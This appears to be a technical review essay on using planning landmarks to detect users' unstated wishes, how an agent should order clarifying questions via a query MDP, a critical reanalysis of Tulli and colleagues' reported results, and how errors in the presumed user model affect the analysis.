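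No plan achieves the task in the rover's own model, so that model has no useful landmarks. The method therefore looks for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the task impossible if added to the controller's model. In this case, the information is which paths the rover can cross. The method then extracts landmarks from a simpler model in which the task still looks possible, and tests them in order in the more detailed model. The first landmark the rover can't achieve becomes the explanation. Here, the rover can't reach the rock because some paths are too rough.

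Sreedharan and colleagues also tested these explanations on people. About 75% of the 60 participants whose answers they kept preferred an explanation that mentioned the unreachable landmark to one that only described a failed plan. This is weak support for landmarks, because two of the three options mentioned one and random choices would have given 67%. In another comparison, 95% of 39 participants preferred an explanation that named the landmark, with or without a failed plan, to a list of several failed plans.

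Their method couldn't have found the tourist's unstated wish, because they assume that the person's model is a simplified version of the robot's, with some facts left out. Comparing two such models can't reveal a lost landmark. Tulli and colleagues' user models can also lack options that the agent has, such as the metro.

The older method could still help the agent explain why it can't include the ferry. Sreedharan and colleagues also cover cases where the robot has a plan but the person insists on a different one. If the agent's model recorded whether the ferry was in service, the agent could treat "go by ferry" as an extra requirement and trace the failure to the tourist's outdated belief.

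More recently, Sikes and Sreedharan compared the two models without landmarks. They gave a language model both planning models and the user's plan, then asked it to work out which goals the user left unstated.

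## Deciding what to ask the user

The agent can't learn from planning alone whether the tourist was looking forward to the ferry, so at some point it has to ask. The list of maximal jointly achievable sets helps it work out which questions it needs to ask.

### When the agent can stop asking

During the conversation, the user has either confirmed a candidate, rejected it or not yet heard about it. Let $K$ be the confirmed candidates and $U$ the ones that are still open. Under the rule that Tulli and colleagues use, the agent stops asking as soon as one of these conditions is true:

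- $K \cup U$ is jointly achievable. The agent can include everything the user might still want, so the remaining answers don't matter.
- $K$ is not jointly achievable. The agent can't give the user everything they want, whatever the remaining answers are.

Checking the rule takes no further planning, because a set is jointly achievable exactly when it is a subset of one of the maximal sets on the list.

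On the city maps, the only maximal set is {port, old town}. At the start, all three candidates are open and only the ferry is outside that set, so the agent asks about the ferry. If the tourist doesn't want it, one trip can include both remaining candidates. If the tourist does want it, the agent knows that it can't meet every wish. Either answer settles the matter, so the agent needs one question instead of three. Starting with the port would be a mistake, because the ferry would still be open whatever the tourist replied.

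Once the rule is met, the agent may still ask whether a long detour, such as the one to the port, is worth making. The counts below exclude these questions.

### Working out the expected number of questions

Ordering the questions takes more thought when reachable candidates conflict. Suppose the walks to the port become one-way, and the only way to leave the port is a bus straight to the museum. The tourist can visit the port and then take the bus, or visit the old town by taking the metro, but can't visit both places. The maximal sets are now {port} and {old town}.

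Tulli and colleagues define the expected cost of asking about a candidate $s$ as

$$Q(U, K, s) = C(s) + P(s)\,V(U \setminus \{s\}, K \cup \{s\}) + (1 - P(s))\,V(U \setminus \{s\}, K).$$

$C(s)$ is the cost of the question, and $P(s)$ is the probability that the user wants $s$. $V$ is the expected cost of the questions that follow. It is zero if the agent can stop, and otherwise the smallest value of $Q$ among the candidates still open.

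Suppose each question costs 1, the tourist is as likely as not to want each candidate, and the answers are independent. If the agent asks about the ferry first, a "yes" ends the questioning. After a "no", the agent asks about the port. If the tourist doesn't want the port, the agent can stop, because it can reach the old town. If the tourist does want it, the agent has to ask about the old town too. Settling the port and the old town therefore takes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 questions on average, and the whole conversation takes

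$$1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75.$$

If the agent asks about the port first, a "no" leaves the ferry and the old town, and one question about the ferry settles both. After a "yes", the agent can't meet every wish if the tourist also wants the ferry or the old town. It asks about one of them, and about the other only if the tourist doesn't want the first, which takes 1.5 questions on average. The total is

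$$1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25.$$

Starting with the port therefore costs half a question more on average.

To find the best plan automatically, Tulli and colleagues turn the recursion into a separate Markov decision process, the query MDP. Its states record what the agent has learned, its actions are questions, and its chance outcomes are the user's answers. Each candidate is open, confirmed or rejected, so $n$ candidates give $3^n$ states. The city has 27, and a task with 12 candidates has

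$$3^{12} = 531{,}441.$$

Every answer leaves one fewer open candidate, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. It can therefore start with the states in which it has every answer and work backwards, solving each state once. With 12 candidates, it has to evaluate about 2.1 million pairs of a state and a next question, which should take seconds. With 20 candidates, there are about 3.5 billion states.

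### Whether to start with what the agent can't reach

Tulli and colleagues propose a shortcut for larger tasks. The agent first asks about every candidate it can't reach, then solves a smaller query MDP for the rest. If it can't reach 4 of 12 candidates, the smaller MDP has only $3^8 = 6{,}561$ states.

They state as a theorem that this order is always optimal. They argue that a "yes" to an unreachable candidate ends the questioning at once, while any other question leaves that candidate unresolved, so the agent will have to ask about it eventually.

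The last step fails when reachable candidates conflict. If the tourist confirms both the port and the old town, the agent already knows it can't meet every wish and never has to ask about the ferry. In the 2025 preprint, Tulli and colleagues assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the theorem then holds if all questions have the same cost. The theorem can fail in the published version, which allows any probabilities.

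Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tourist wants the ferry and a 99% chance for each of the other two places.

| First question | Expected number of questions |
|---|---|
| Ferry | 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.99) ≈ 2.97 |
| Port | 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.01) + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 2.01 |

The user almost always answers "no" to the question about the ferry, and the agent then usually has to ask two more questions. If the agent asks about the port first, the user almost always answers "yes", then "yes" to the old town, and the agent can stop there.

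The odds don't have to be this extreme. Let $f$ be the probability that the tourist wants the ferry, and let $p$ be the probability for each of the other places, with $p$ at least as large as $f$. Starting with the ferry takes $1 + (1 - f)(1 + p)$ questions on average, and starting with the port takes $2 + p(1 - p)$. The port is the better start when

$$f < \frac{p^2}{1 + p}.$$

If the port and the old town each have a 50% chance, the agent should start with the port when the ferry's chance is below one in six. If they each have a 30% chance, the ferry's chance must be below about 7%.

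The theorem can be repaired for questions that count equally and have independent answers. The agent can then safely start with an unreachable candidate if the user is at least as likely to want it as any other candidate. Suppose the ferry is such a candidate and a plan asks about another candidate just before it. The earlier question can end the conversation only if the user says "yes" and this creates a conflict. That is no more likely than a "yes" to the ferry, which would also end the conversation, so swapping the two can't increase the expected number of questions. Repeated swaps bring the ferry to the front.

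In practice, the mistake matters less than the table suggests. When the agent starts with the port, about 98% of conversations end with the tourist wanting both places and the agent unable to visit both. If the tourist then gives up the old town, the agent still has to mention the ferry, which cancels most of the saving from asking fewer questions. Asking about unreachable candidates first is a reasonable default, but an agent with a dozen or fewer candidates can solve the full query MDP instead.

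### Ordering questions without solving the whole process

The same problem comes up when a doctor chooses which tests to run. In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of this research, Ünlüyurt (2025) describes tasks in which someone pays to learn yes-or-no facts one at a time, until those facts settle a larger question. For the agent, the larger question is whether the user's wishes are impossible to meet together. In the variant with the bus, they are impossible if the user wants

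$$\text{ferry} \lor (\text{port} \land \text{old town}).$$

When a single "yes" would settle the larger question, the best order is by the effort of asking divided by the probability of a "yes", lowest first. This covers every task in which one trip can include all the reachable candidates, because only the unreachable ones then need questions. Suppose the tourist's map also has an unavoidable lighthouse that has since closed. There is a 60% chance that the tourist wants to see the lighthouse and a 10% chance that they want the ferry. Starting with the lighthouse takes 1.4 questions on average, and starting with the ferry takes 1.9. Tulli and colleagues write that the order of unreachable candidates doesn't matter, but it does unless they all have the same ratio.

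A single "no" resolves a conflict such as the one between the port and the old town, so the agent should divide the burden of each question by the probability of a "no" and ask the question with the lowest result first. If the questions are equally burdensome, it starts with the candidate the user is least likely to want.

If no candidate belongs to more than one conflict, the agent can settle the conflicts one at a time. For each conflict, it divides the expected number of questions needed to settle it by the probability that the user wants everything in it, and it starts with the lowest ratio. At even odds, the ratio is 2 for the ferry and 6 for the port and the old town together, so the agent starts with the ferry. With the skewed odds, the ratios are 100 and about 2, so it starts with the port and the old town. Both results agree with the recursion.

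Conflicts often overlap, for example when each stop adds a fixed number of minutes and the tourist has to arrive by closing time. Finding the best order of questions under this kind of limit is NP-hard, according to *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013), so no known method is fast in all cases. The problem is easy if all the questions take the same effort to answer and all the odds are even, because the agent can ask about the longest stop first. For other cases, Ünlüyurt lists a method whose expected total effort is at most three times the lowest possible.

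*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which a robot asks a person which side effects they will allow, such as dirtying a carpet. The robot stops asking when it finds a route with only permitted side effects or determines that none exists.

They too found that the best first question depends on how likely the person is to allow each side effect. In one example, two routes share a side effect, and each also has one of its own. If there is a 50% chance that the person allows the shared side effect and a 60% chance for each of the others, the robot should ask about the shared one first. It then needs 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 if it starts with one of the others. If the chances are 90% for the shared one and 10% for each of the others, the robot should start with one of the others,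 because it can probably rule out both routes with two questions.

Zhang and colleagues' program took about 41 seconds to find the best question when there were 14 carpets. They got nearly the same results with much less computation by choosing the question they expected to bring the robot closest to either ending. An agent with too many candidates for the query MDP could use a similar rule.

All these methods need probabilities, which could come from the user's own plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the user has supplied a plan. They consider a fact more likely to be part of the user's real goal if adding it to the stated goal would make the plan's length look more sensible. For example, a tourist who plans a long walk past a particular church probably wants to see the church.

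This doesn't help with landmarks, because every plan on the tourist's map already passes through the port, the ferry and the old town. Requiring any of them leaves the best plan unchanged, so the method gives all three the same probability. To distinguish between them, the agent needs other information, such as what earlier tourists wanted. Without it, the agent may as well treat the candidates as equally likely, and then it is optimal to ask about the unreachable ones first.

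The candidates may also be related. A tourist who wants the ferry probably likes harbours, so a "yes" to the ferry should raise the estimate for the port. Ünlüyurt notes that finding the best order for the questions becomes hard when the answers depend on one another, even if a single "yes" is enough to end the questioning.

### Wording the questions

Asking "Do you need anything else?" won't help the tourist, so the agent has to ask about particular facts. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?"

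Research on doctors' questions shows that general questions can work when people already have something in mind. The review *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but a typical opening question often brings out only one. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor* summarises a 2007 study in which Heritage, Robinson and colleagues compared two follow-up questions. Among patients who came with more than one concern, 90% said yes when the doctor asked if there was "something" else, compared with 53% for "anything" else. Asking about "something" else eliminated more than three-quarters of cases in which patients left with unmet concerns, while asking about "anything" else worked about as well as asking no extra question.

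Those patients knew what else was bothering them, but the tourist has nothing to add. Changing "anything" to "something" in the question is therefore unlikely to get the tourist to mention the port.

A question about a particular fact can still fail if it doesn't separate what the user wants from what the user thinks the trip requires. In an illustration by Tulli and colleagues, the robot asks, "I cannot reach this subgoal, is this necessary?" A tourist who believes the ferry is the only way across would say yes, even if they get seasick. After that one answer, the agent would stop asking and wrongly conclude that it couldn't satisfy the tourist.

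The agent should correct the mistaken belief before it asks. It could say, "The ferry has stopped running, but you can get to the museum by metro. Would you be sorry to miss the boat ride?" The tourist can then say whether the boat ride itself matters.

When the agent asks about a place it can reach, it should also say how much longer going there would make the trip. The tourist might enjoy the port if it were on the way but not want to walk four extra moves to see it. Tulli and colleagues' model treats each candidate as either wanted or unwanted, so the agent has to mention the detour in its question. "Shall I take you straight to the museum, or by way of the port, which takes longer?" lets the tourist take the extra distance into account. This wording also avoids "would you mind?", which people sometimes answer with "yes, that's fine", so a program that looks only for the word "yes" would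 record the opposite of what they meant.

Asking several questions in one message can be less trouble for the user than asking them separately, because each message is an interruption. Ünlüyurt describes versions of the testing problem in which several tests can be run together for a fixed cost plus an additional cost for each test. Suppose an interruption counts as 1 unit of trouble and each question in a message adds 0.2. In the variant with the bus, one message about all three places comes to 1.6 units. Asking about them separately in the best order, with the ferry first, takes an average of 1.75 questions at even odds, which comes to 1.75 × 1.2 = 2.1 units. The single message is therefore less trouble, even though the user answers more questions.

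### When the agent can't do what the user wants

If the user confirms something impossible, Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm returns only "No plan exists". Zhang and colleagues' robot tells the user it can't achieve the goal safely. A tourist who saw only "No plan exists" would think the museum was out of reach, although it is only two moves away by metro.

Sreedharan and colleagues developed more useful explanations for impossible tasks, which include a fact the user is missing and the landmark that fact makes unreachable. In one example, a customer asks for a single taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking service recommends two. The service should tell her that a new city rule limits taxis to two passengers, so one taxi can never hold three of them, let alone four. Likewise, the tourist needs to hear that the ferry service has ended, so the boat ride is impossible, but that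 the museum can still be reached.

Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, look for the earliest obstacle. In their example, a rover has to collect two samples and return to base with a limited battery. Their method first ignores the battery and finds seven places that every route must pass through. It then adds the battery limit and reports the sixth place, the first one the rover can't reach.

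That one place is enough to explain the failure, because the rover has no way around it. But on the tourist's map, the agent can still get to the old town by metro, even though it comes after the ferry. If the agent stopped at the first obstacle, the tourist might think the old town was out of reach too. The agent should check the candidates on either side of the obstacle and tell the tourist which ones it can still include.

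If the agent can reach each place but not all of them together, it should name the conflict and let the user choose. In the variant with the bus, it could say, "I can take you through the port or the old town, but not both. Which would you prefer?" The agent can then treat the place the tourist gives up as a "no" and apply the stopping rule again.

The agent can do the same if the tourist decides to go without the ferry. On the original city map, that leaves only the port and the old town as open candidates, and one trip can include both, so the agent needs no more questions. In the variant, the agent still has to settle the port and the old town. If it always continues after a "yes" to the ferry, the average number of questions at even odds rises from 1.75 to 2.5, not counting any final choice between the two places.

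The agent should wait for the tourist's decision before setting off. Someone who was going mainly for the boat ride may not want to visit the museum at all.

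## What the experiments measured

Tulli and colleagues tested their method by counting the agent's questions in simulated grid worlds and then by having 54 people choose between two robots. Both tests compared an agent that picks its questions strategically with one that asks about everything.

### Question counts in four grid worlds

In the simulations, an agent crosses a square grid of 16, 36 or 64 positions. The Maze grid has randomly placed obstacles, and the Four Rooms grid is divided into rooms joined by doorways. Puddle adds a penalty for walking through puddles. Rocks has valuable rocks to collect and dangerous ones to avoid.

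For the main results, Tulli and colleagues generated 20 possible user models and gave each its own random obstacles, covering 10% of the grid, or only one or two squares in the smallest grids. They ran each setting three times. They compared an agent that asked about every bottleneck state in the user models with one that used the query MDP and stopped once further answers couldn't matter.

The fourth and fifth columns below show the average number of questions. The last column compares those two averages directly.

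| World | Positions | Reported saving | Strategic | Asking about everything | Saving implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 16 | 22.0% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 33% |
| Maze | 36 | 35.6% | 3.8 | 6.8 | 44% |
| Maze | 64 | 71.9% | 3.2 | 11.6 | 72% |
| Four Rooms | 16 | 0.0% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 46% |
| Four Rooms | 36 | 13.3% | 3.2 | 3.7 | 14% |
| Four Rooms | 64 | 0.0% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0% |
| Puddle | 16 | 26.7% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 31% |
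| Puddle | 36 | 40.7% | 4.3 | 7.7 | 44% |
| Rocks | 16 | 41.1% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Rocks | 36 | 33.7% | 4.1 | 6.9 | 41% |

The strategic agent needed three or four questions in most settings, regardless of grid size. Asking about everything took more questions in the larger mazes, so the strategic agent saved the most questions there. Tulli and colleagues report similar results for Puddle and Rocks at 64 positions. The largest Four Rooms grid had few candidates, and the strategic agent saved no questions there.

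The savings also varied a lot between runs. In the 16-position maze, they averaged 22% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so some runs must have saved little or nothing.

The program was slow for such small worlds. At 64 positions, it took a reported 308 seconds in Maze and 325 in Four Rooms, on a server with 64 processor cores. Asking about unreachable candidates first, which should shrink the query MDP, made the program 5% faster in Maze and no faster in Four Rooms. Four Rooms took longer than Maze even though it had far fewer candidates, so most of the time probably went into work that depends on grid size.

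With 10 user models and 10% obstacles, finding the bottlenecks took about 1.7 seconds, and with 5 models it took about half as long. Raising the share of obstacles to 15% increased the time to 27.4 seconds in Maze and 13.7 seconds in Rocks. Tulli and colleagues attribute the increase to more complex environments. This is a little surprising, because extra obstacles leave fewer positions to test. Tulli and colleagues don't give the grid sizes for these times.

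### Figures that do not fit together

The first Four Rooms row can't be right. The reported saving is 0.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, so no run saved any questions. The two averages should then be equal, but they are 2.0 and 3.7.

Smaller gaps between the two saving columns may come from averaging rather than mistakes. Suppose the strategic agent asks two questions in each of two runs, while the other agent asks two in the first and six in the second. The savings in the two runs are 0% and 67%, which average 33%, but the average counts of 2 and 4 give a saving of 50%. If the saving were zero in every run, though, the average counts would be equal, so averaging cannot explain a difference of 1.7 questions.

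A copying error could explain this. The count for asking about everything is 3.7 ± 0.7 in both of the smaller Four Rooms grids. If the entry for the smallest grid should have been 2.0, the 0% would be correct. But Tulli and colleagues list their result on that grid among their strongest, with p < 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal.) If the saving was zero, that p-value can't refer to a difference in question counts.

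The p-values that the text presents as evidence of fewer questions, p < 0.001 for Four Rooms and p = 0.012 for Rocks, may be about execution time instead. They appear in a figure with an axis in seconds and a caption about execution times. The figure also gives p = 0.071 for Maze and p = 0.085 for Puddle, which do not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. In the 36-position grids, none of the three reported p-values meets it (0.053 for Puddle, 0.073 for Rocks and 0.411 for Four Rooms).

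The question counts are not enough to determine what the p-values compare. With nine runs per method, a standard t-test on the counts would give about 0.07 for Maze, close to the reported value, but about 0.001 for Rocks, well below the reported 0.012.

The number of runs is also unclear. An average of three whole numbers, rounded to one decimal place, ends in .0, .3 or .7. Of the 20 average question counts in the table, 14 end in some other digit, so those 14 must combine more than three runs or include counts that were already averages.

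Another problem with the 64-position results is that the counts for asking about everything are almost exactly double the number of "human bottlenecks" in both Maze and Four Rooms. Tulli and colleagues report counts of 11.6 ± 2.9 and 5.8 ± 1.5, respectively, in Maze, and 3.2 ± 1.0 and 1.6 ± 0.5 in Four Rooms.

If the bottleneck column is the number of candidates, asking about each one once would take 5.8 questions in Maze, so the strategic agent's 3.2 would save 45%, not 72%. In Four Rooms, the strategic agent would ask two questions per candidate. If the program counted every question twice for both agents, the counts would be wrong but the percentages would still be correct. The column might instead be an average per user model, with the questions covering the candidates of all 20 models together, but then it would be a strange coincidence for both the averages and the spreads to double.

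The surest way to resolve this would be to rerun the simulations using the code the paper links to. Until someone does, the large saving in the 64-position maze is plausible, because the agent doesn't need to ask about candidates it can include anyway, but I would be much less confident in the exact percentages.

### One question against twenty-two

The user study tested whether people like being asked fewer questions. Tulli and colleagues recruited 54 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They randomly assigned 28 to the tour scenario, in which people expected to pass the port on the way to a museum, and 26 to the office scenario, in which people expected dark roast coffee.

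Each participant saw two robots ask questions and then watched a video of each doing the task. One robot asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions in the tour scenario and 5 in the office. The other asked one question about a bottleneck state the algorithm had selected. Participants then said which robot they would buy.

| Scenario | Chose the one-question robot | Share | p-value |
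|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 20 of 28 | 71.4% | 0.03 |
| Office | 17 of 26 | 65.4% | 0.16 |
| Both | 37 of 54 | 68.5% | 0.009 |

The overall preference is unlikely to be due to chance, although with 54 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 79%. The office result on its own isn't statistically significant. Tulli and colleagues found no significant difference between the scenarios and concluded that the preference is robust across contexts, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The data are compatible with anything from a preference 19 percentage points weaker in the tour scenario than in the office to one 31 points stronger.

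It is also hard to know how much landmarks contributed to the result. The talkative robot asked about every location or action, whereas its counterpart in the simulations asked only about bottlenecks. Participants may have preferred the other robot only because it asked one question instead of 22. A third robot that asked one question about a randomly chosen place would have helped to separate these explanations. A fourth that asked nothing would have shown whether participants valued the question at all.

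The participants also rated both robots on six scales, including competence, reliability and trust. The paper doesn't report those ratings.

Tulli and colleagues report that participants' answers to the robots' questions matched the ones that would lead to the best execution of the task 68.1% of the time, with an average of 4.08 mistakes per person. They take the mistakes as confirmation that users hold assumptions that differ from what is best for the robot to do.

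Between 96.4% and 100% of participants gave answers marked wrong on questions about loading coffee beans, and 85.7% did so on a question about visiting a station called D4. When almost everyone misses a question, the problem could be the wording or the answer key.

These error figures seem to come from 59 people rather than the same 54. Reportedly, 18.6% of participants made at most two mistakes and 42.4% made exactly four. Those percentages match 11 and 25 people out of 59, but no whole number of people out of 54 gives either one. The average of 4.08 mistakes is also impossible for 54 people but fits 241 mistakes among 59. Perhaps the error analysis included five people whose choice of robot didn't count.

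The averages for the two scenarios are also odd. Tulli and colleagues report 2.37 mistakes per participant for navigation and 1.71 for the office, and suggest that the office questions were clearer. Each person took part in only one scenario, so the overall average should lie between those two numbers. Instead it is their sum, which suggests that they divided each scenario's mistakes by the number of participants in the whole study.

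If so, and if about half the participants were in each scenario, they made roughly 4.7 mistakes on 22 questions in the tour and 3.4 on 5 in the office. Overall accuracy would be about 70%, close to the reported figure. The office questions would have been much harder, with about two in three answers counted as wrong. That error rate matters for a robot that asks one question and treats the answer as final.

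### What the tests left out

The simulations measured how many questions the agent asks before it finds a policy that satisfies the user or establishes that there is none. The agent is sure to reach one of these outcomes if the method's assumptions hold. The method assumes that everything the user wants but doesn't say is a bottleneck state of some model in the agent's set, and that the user answers every question correctly. In the user study, the scenarios told participants what to believe and what to want. Neither test therefore shows how often the method finds requirements that real people hold.

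The results also don't show how many questions were about things nobody wanted. An agent that asks few questions can still ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 609 questions that computer-using agents asked simulated users and found that only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

The third gap is in the agent's set of user models. Tulli and colleagues tested sets of 5, 10 and 20 models but didn't report what happens when the user's actual model isn't in the set. Random obstacles also imitate human misconceptions poorly, because some misconceptions are much more likely than others, and people who use the same old guidebook make the same mistakes.

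No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, nine months after Tulli and colleagues published the paper. The nearest follow-up, by Sikes and Sreedharan, counted both the hidden goals that language models recovered and the extra goals they wrongly added. This scoring is an improvement, but the user was another language model and the method didn't use landmarks.

### Scoring the questions

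Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, offer a useful starting point for measuring the quality of an agent's questions. They removed or obscured between three and five pieces of essential information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. They then scored agents on precision, the share of questions that were about a missing piece, and recall, the share of missing pieces that the questions resolved. The combined score is

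$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

Both parts need some adjustment for landmark analysis. An agent that takes the tourist through the old town without asking has met the wish, but recall based on questions alone would count it as a miss. Let $W$ be the things a user wanted and didn't mention, $A$ the things the agent asked about, and $M$ the things its final plan includes. A fairer measure is

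$$\text{recall} = \frac{|W \cap (A \cup M)|}{|W|}.$$

Precision has a different problem. If the tourist doesn't care about the ferry, the agent's question about it lowers precision, even though the agent had to ask to know that it could meet every wish. A question is wasted only if no answer could change what the agent does next.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a solver to compute how much each missing fact could change the best decision. An experiment on landmarks could report both numbers, since even a useful question about something unwanted takes the user's time.

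### An experiment with real wishes

To measure recall, researchers need to know what participants want without putting the idea into their heads. One way would be to have people plan a video tour of an unfamiliar town and then watch it for 20 minutes, so that they care about what the tour passes. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Each participant studies a map of the town. Half get an outdated map on which every route to the museum passes the port, and half get a current map that also shows the metro.
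2. Participants ask for a tour to the museum in their own words.
3. An agent plans the tour. Depending on the group, it uses landmark analysis, asks about every landmark, asks the same number of questions about random places, asks only "anything else?", or asks nothing.
4. Participants see the planned route and can object to it.
5. Everyone then sees the current map and decides which places to add, knowing how much longer each would make the tour.

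The objections in step 4 would give the least prompted evidence of what people had been counting on. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of people working with spreadsheet agents, similarly had a separate category for requirements that participants mentioned only after seeing the agent's edits. Step 5 is also necessary because some people won't notice that the port is missing.

Comparing the two maps would test the method's assumption that people leave out requirements they expect to be met anyway. Among people who turn out to want the port, those with the outdated map should mention it less often in their request, because they think they will pass it anyway. If both groups mention it equally often, people are leaving it out for some other reason.

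This comparison is stronger than judging people's reasons afterwards, as the annotators in *BASIS* (2026) did. They read conversations between programmers and coding agents. For 47 conversations with incomplete or incorrect instructions, they judged whether the gap came from limits in the user's mental picture of the project. But because their approach uses real work, it could show how common such omissions are outside the laboratory.

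Because the researchers supply the map, they know more about the user's actual model than they normally would. They could give some agents a set of models that includes this map, others a set in which the closest model lacks one connection, and the rest a set in which every model is badly wrong. Differences in recall and wasted questions would show how much the method depends on having the right model. A short quiz on the map would identify participants who had misread it.

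The researchers should also test the tasks beforehand. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without asking, and that at least one agent usually completed when it had all the information. Likewise, a town is unsuitable if the agent's shortest route passes the port, because the agent would then satisfy the tourist by luck.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing user study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% recall, it would need about 80 unstated wishes in each group. If 30% of participants have one such wish, each group would need about 270 people.

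## What happens when the user's model is wrong

The agent's estimate of the user's beliefs will usually contain mistakes. Depending on the mistake, the landmark analysis may miss a requirement or produce one the user doesn't have.

Let $F(\pi)$ be the set of facts that are true at some point during plan $\pi$. The landmarks of a model $M$ are the facts that all its plans share:

$$L(M) = \bigcap_{\pi \in Plans(M)} F(\pi).$$

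Landmarks are the facts that hold at some point in every plan, so adding a plan can remove landmarks but cannot add any. If the presumed model allows plans the user doesn't know of, the list may omit some of the user's real landmarks. It may also include false landmarks if the model lacks plans the user knows of.

Suppose the agent thinks the tourist remembers an old bus from the beach to the old town, but the bus no longer runs and the tourist has never heard of it. Adding that connection to the presumed map makes the port and the ferry look avoidable.

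Suppose instead that the agent leaves the walk from the hotel to the beach off the presumed map, even though the tourist knows it well. Every route on that map then starts with the market.

| Presumed map | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Correct | Port, ferry, old town |
| Bus from beach to old town added | Old town |
| Walk from hotel to beach removed | Market, port, ferry, old town |
| Both mistakes | Market, port, old town |

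With the bus added, the agent takes the three-move metro trip through the old town without asking any questions. A tourist who was looking forward to the ferry gets no warning, and nothing in the agent's calculations looks wrong.

With the walk removed, the agent may make a pointless detour to the market, which adds two moves to a metro trip. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the tourist wants to see the market, it expects to waste 1.4 moves by going. Asking a question counts as two moves, so the agent goes without asking. But the tourist knows that the market is avoidable, so a tourist who wanted to see it would probably have said so. If four in five would, only 8% of those who don't mention the market want to see it, and the expected waste is 1.8 moves.

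With both mistakes, the agent gains a false candidate and loses a real one. The list still has three entries, so its length doesn't show that anything is wrong.

Many mistakes make no difference. Of the 45 one-way connections the agent could wrongly add to the tourist's map, only 12 remove a candidate. The map already has 11 connections. Removing one of them creates a false candidate in four cases, changes nothing in four, and leaves no route to the museum in three.

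### Keeping many possible models

An agent that is unsure of the user's beliefs can keep several possible models of them and take the union of the models' landmarks. The union includes all the user's landmarks if one of the models is the user's actual model. It also includes them all if one is a stricter model that has at least one plan and allows only plans that the user's model also allows, because that stricter model has all the user's landmarks.

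Tulli and colleagues allow the set to include every conceivable model. If it does, every state becomes a candidate and the user's beliefs no longer affect what the agent does.

On the city map, all six places between the hotel and the museum would be candidates. The agent can visit five of them in seven moves if it walks from the hotel through the market, port and beach, returns to the hotel, then takes the metro through the station and the old town. It would therefore ask only about the ferry, and if the answer was no, it would take the tourist through every other place in the city. In a maze with 64 positions, there would be 62 candidates, and adding a memory bit for each would produce about $3 \times 10^{20}$ states.

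Tulli and colleagues add that, in practice, an agent can learn a smaller set of models. The method must then assume that this set still covers the user's beliefs, a much stronger assumption than it needs when it allows every model.

The agent could instead take the intersection, keeping only the landmarks that all the models share. This avoids false candidates if the user's model is in the set, but a single permissive model can empty the list. The three maps from the earlier example, with their probabilities, show the difference:

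| Place | Ferry only (78%) | Ferry and metro (20%) | Metro only (2%) | Chance of being a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | yes | no | no | 78% |
| Ferry | yes | no | no | 78% |
| Old town | yes | no | no | 78% |
| Station | no | no | yes | 2% |

The union contains all four places and the intersection contains none. The intersection is more useful when the agent is unsure about its own model. If the agent doesn't know whether the direct metro line to the museum is running, it should set a candidate aside only if that candidate is unavoidable both with and without the line.

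Probabilities allow something between these extremes. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that X is a landmark for the user, $w$ the share of users who want X, and $m$ the share of those who would mention it if they knew it was avoidable. If nobody mentions X without wanting it, the chance that a silent user wants X is

$$P(W \mid N) = \frac{w\,[\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)]}{w\,[\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)] + 1 - w}.$$

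With $w = 0.3$ and $m = 0.8$, this gives 26% for the port and 8% for the station. The agent can use these figures to decide whether to include a place, ask about it or skip it. It should still protect an unlikely candidate if missing it would be serious. Weighting can't help with a belief that none of the models contains.

### Landmarks in incomplete models

Listing every possible model becomes impractical when many parts of the model are uncertain. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, studied models in which some of the listed preconditions and effects may or may not apply. With 80% of a kitchen domain uncertain, the model could be completed in about $6 \times 10^{25}$ ways on average.

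Pereira's method uses a single optimistic version instead. It ignores possible preconditions and all delete effects, and counts possible add effects as real. A landmark is definite if the method finds it through an action's known add effect, and possible if the method finds it only through a possible add effect.

A small example has four facts, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $g$. At the start, $p$ and $q$ are true, and the goal is $g$.

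| Action | Requires | May require | Adds | May add | Deletes | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $p$, $q$ | $r$ | | $r$ | | $p$ |
| $b$ | $p$ | | $r$ | | $p$ | $q$ |
| $c$ | $r$ | $q$ | $g$ | | | |

Pereira's thesis lists $p$, $r$ and $g$ as definite landmarks and $q$ as a possible one. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, use the same example but list $p$ as only a possible landmark. The five doubts give 32 complete models, few enough to check by hand. Six of these have no plan. $p$, $r$ and $g$ are causal landmarks in all of the other 26, while $q$ is a causal landmark in 10 of them, so the thesis's labels are better.

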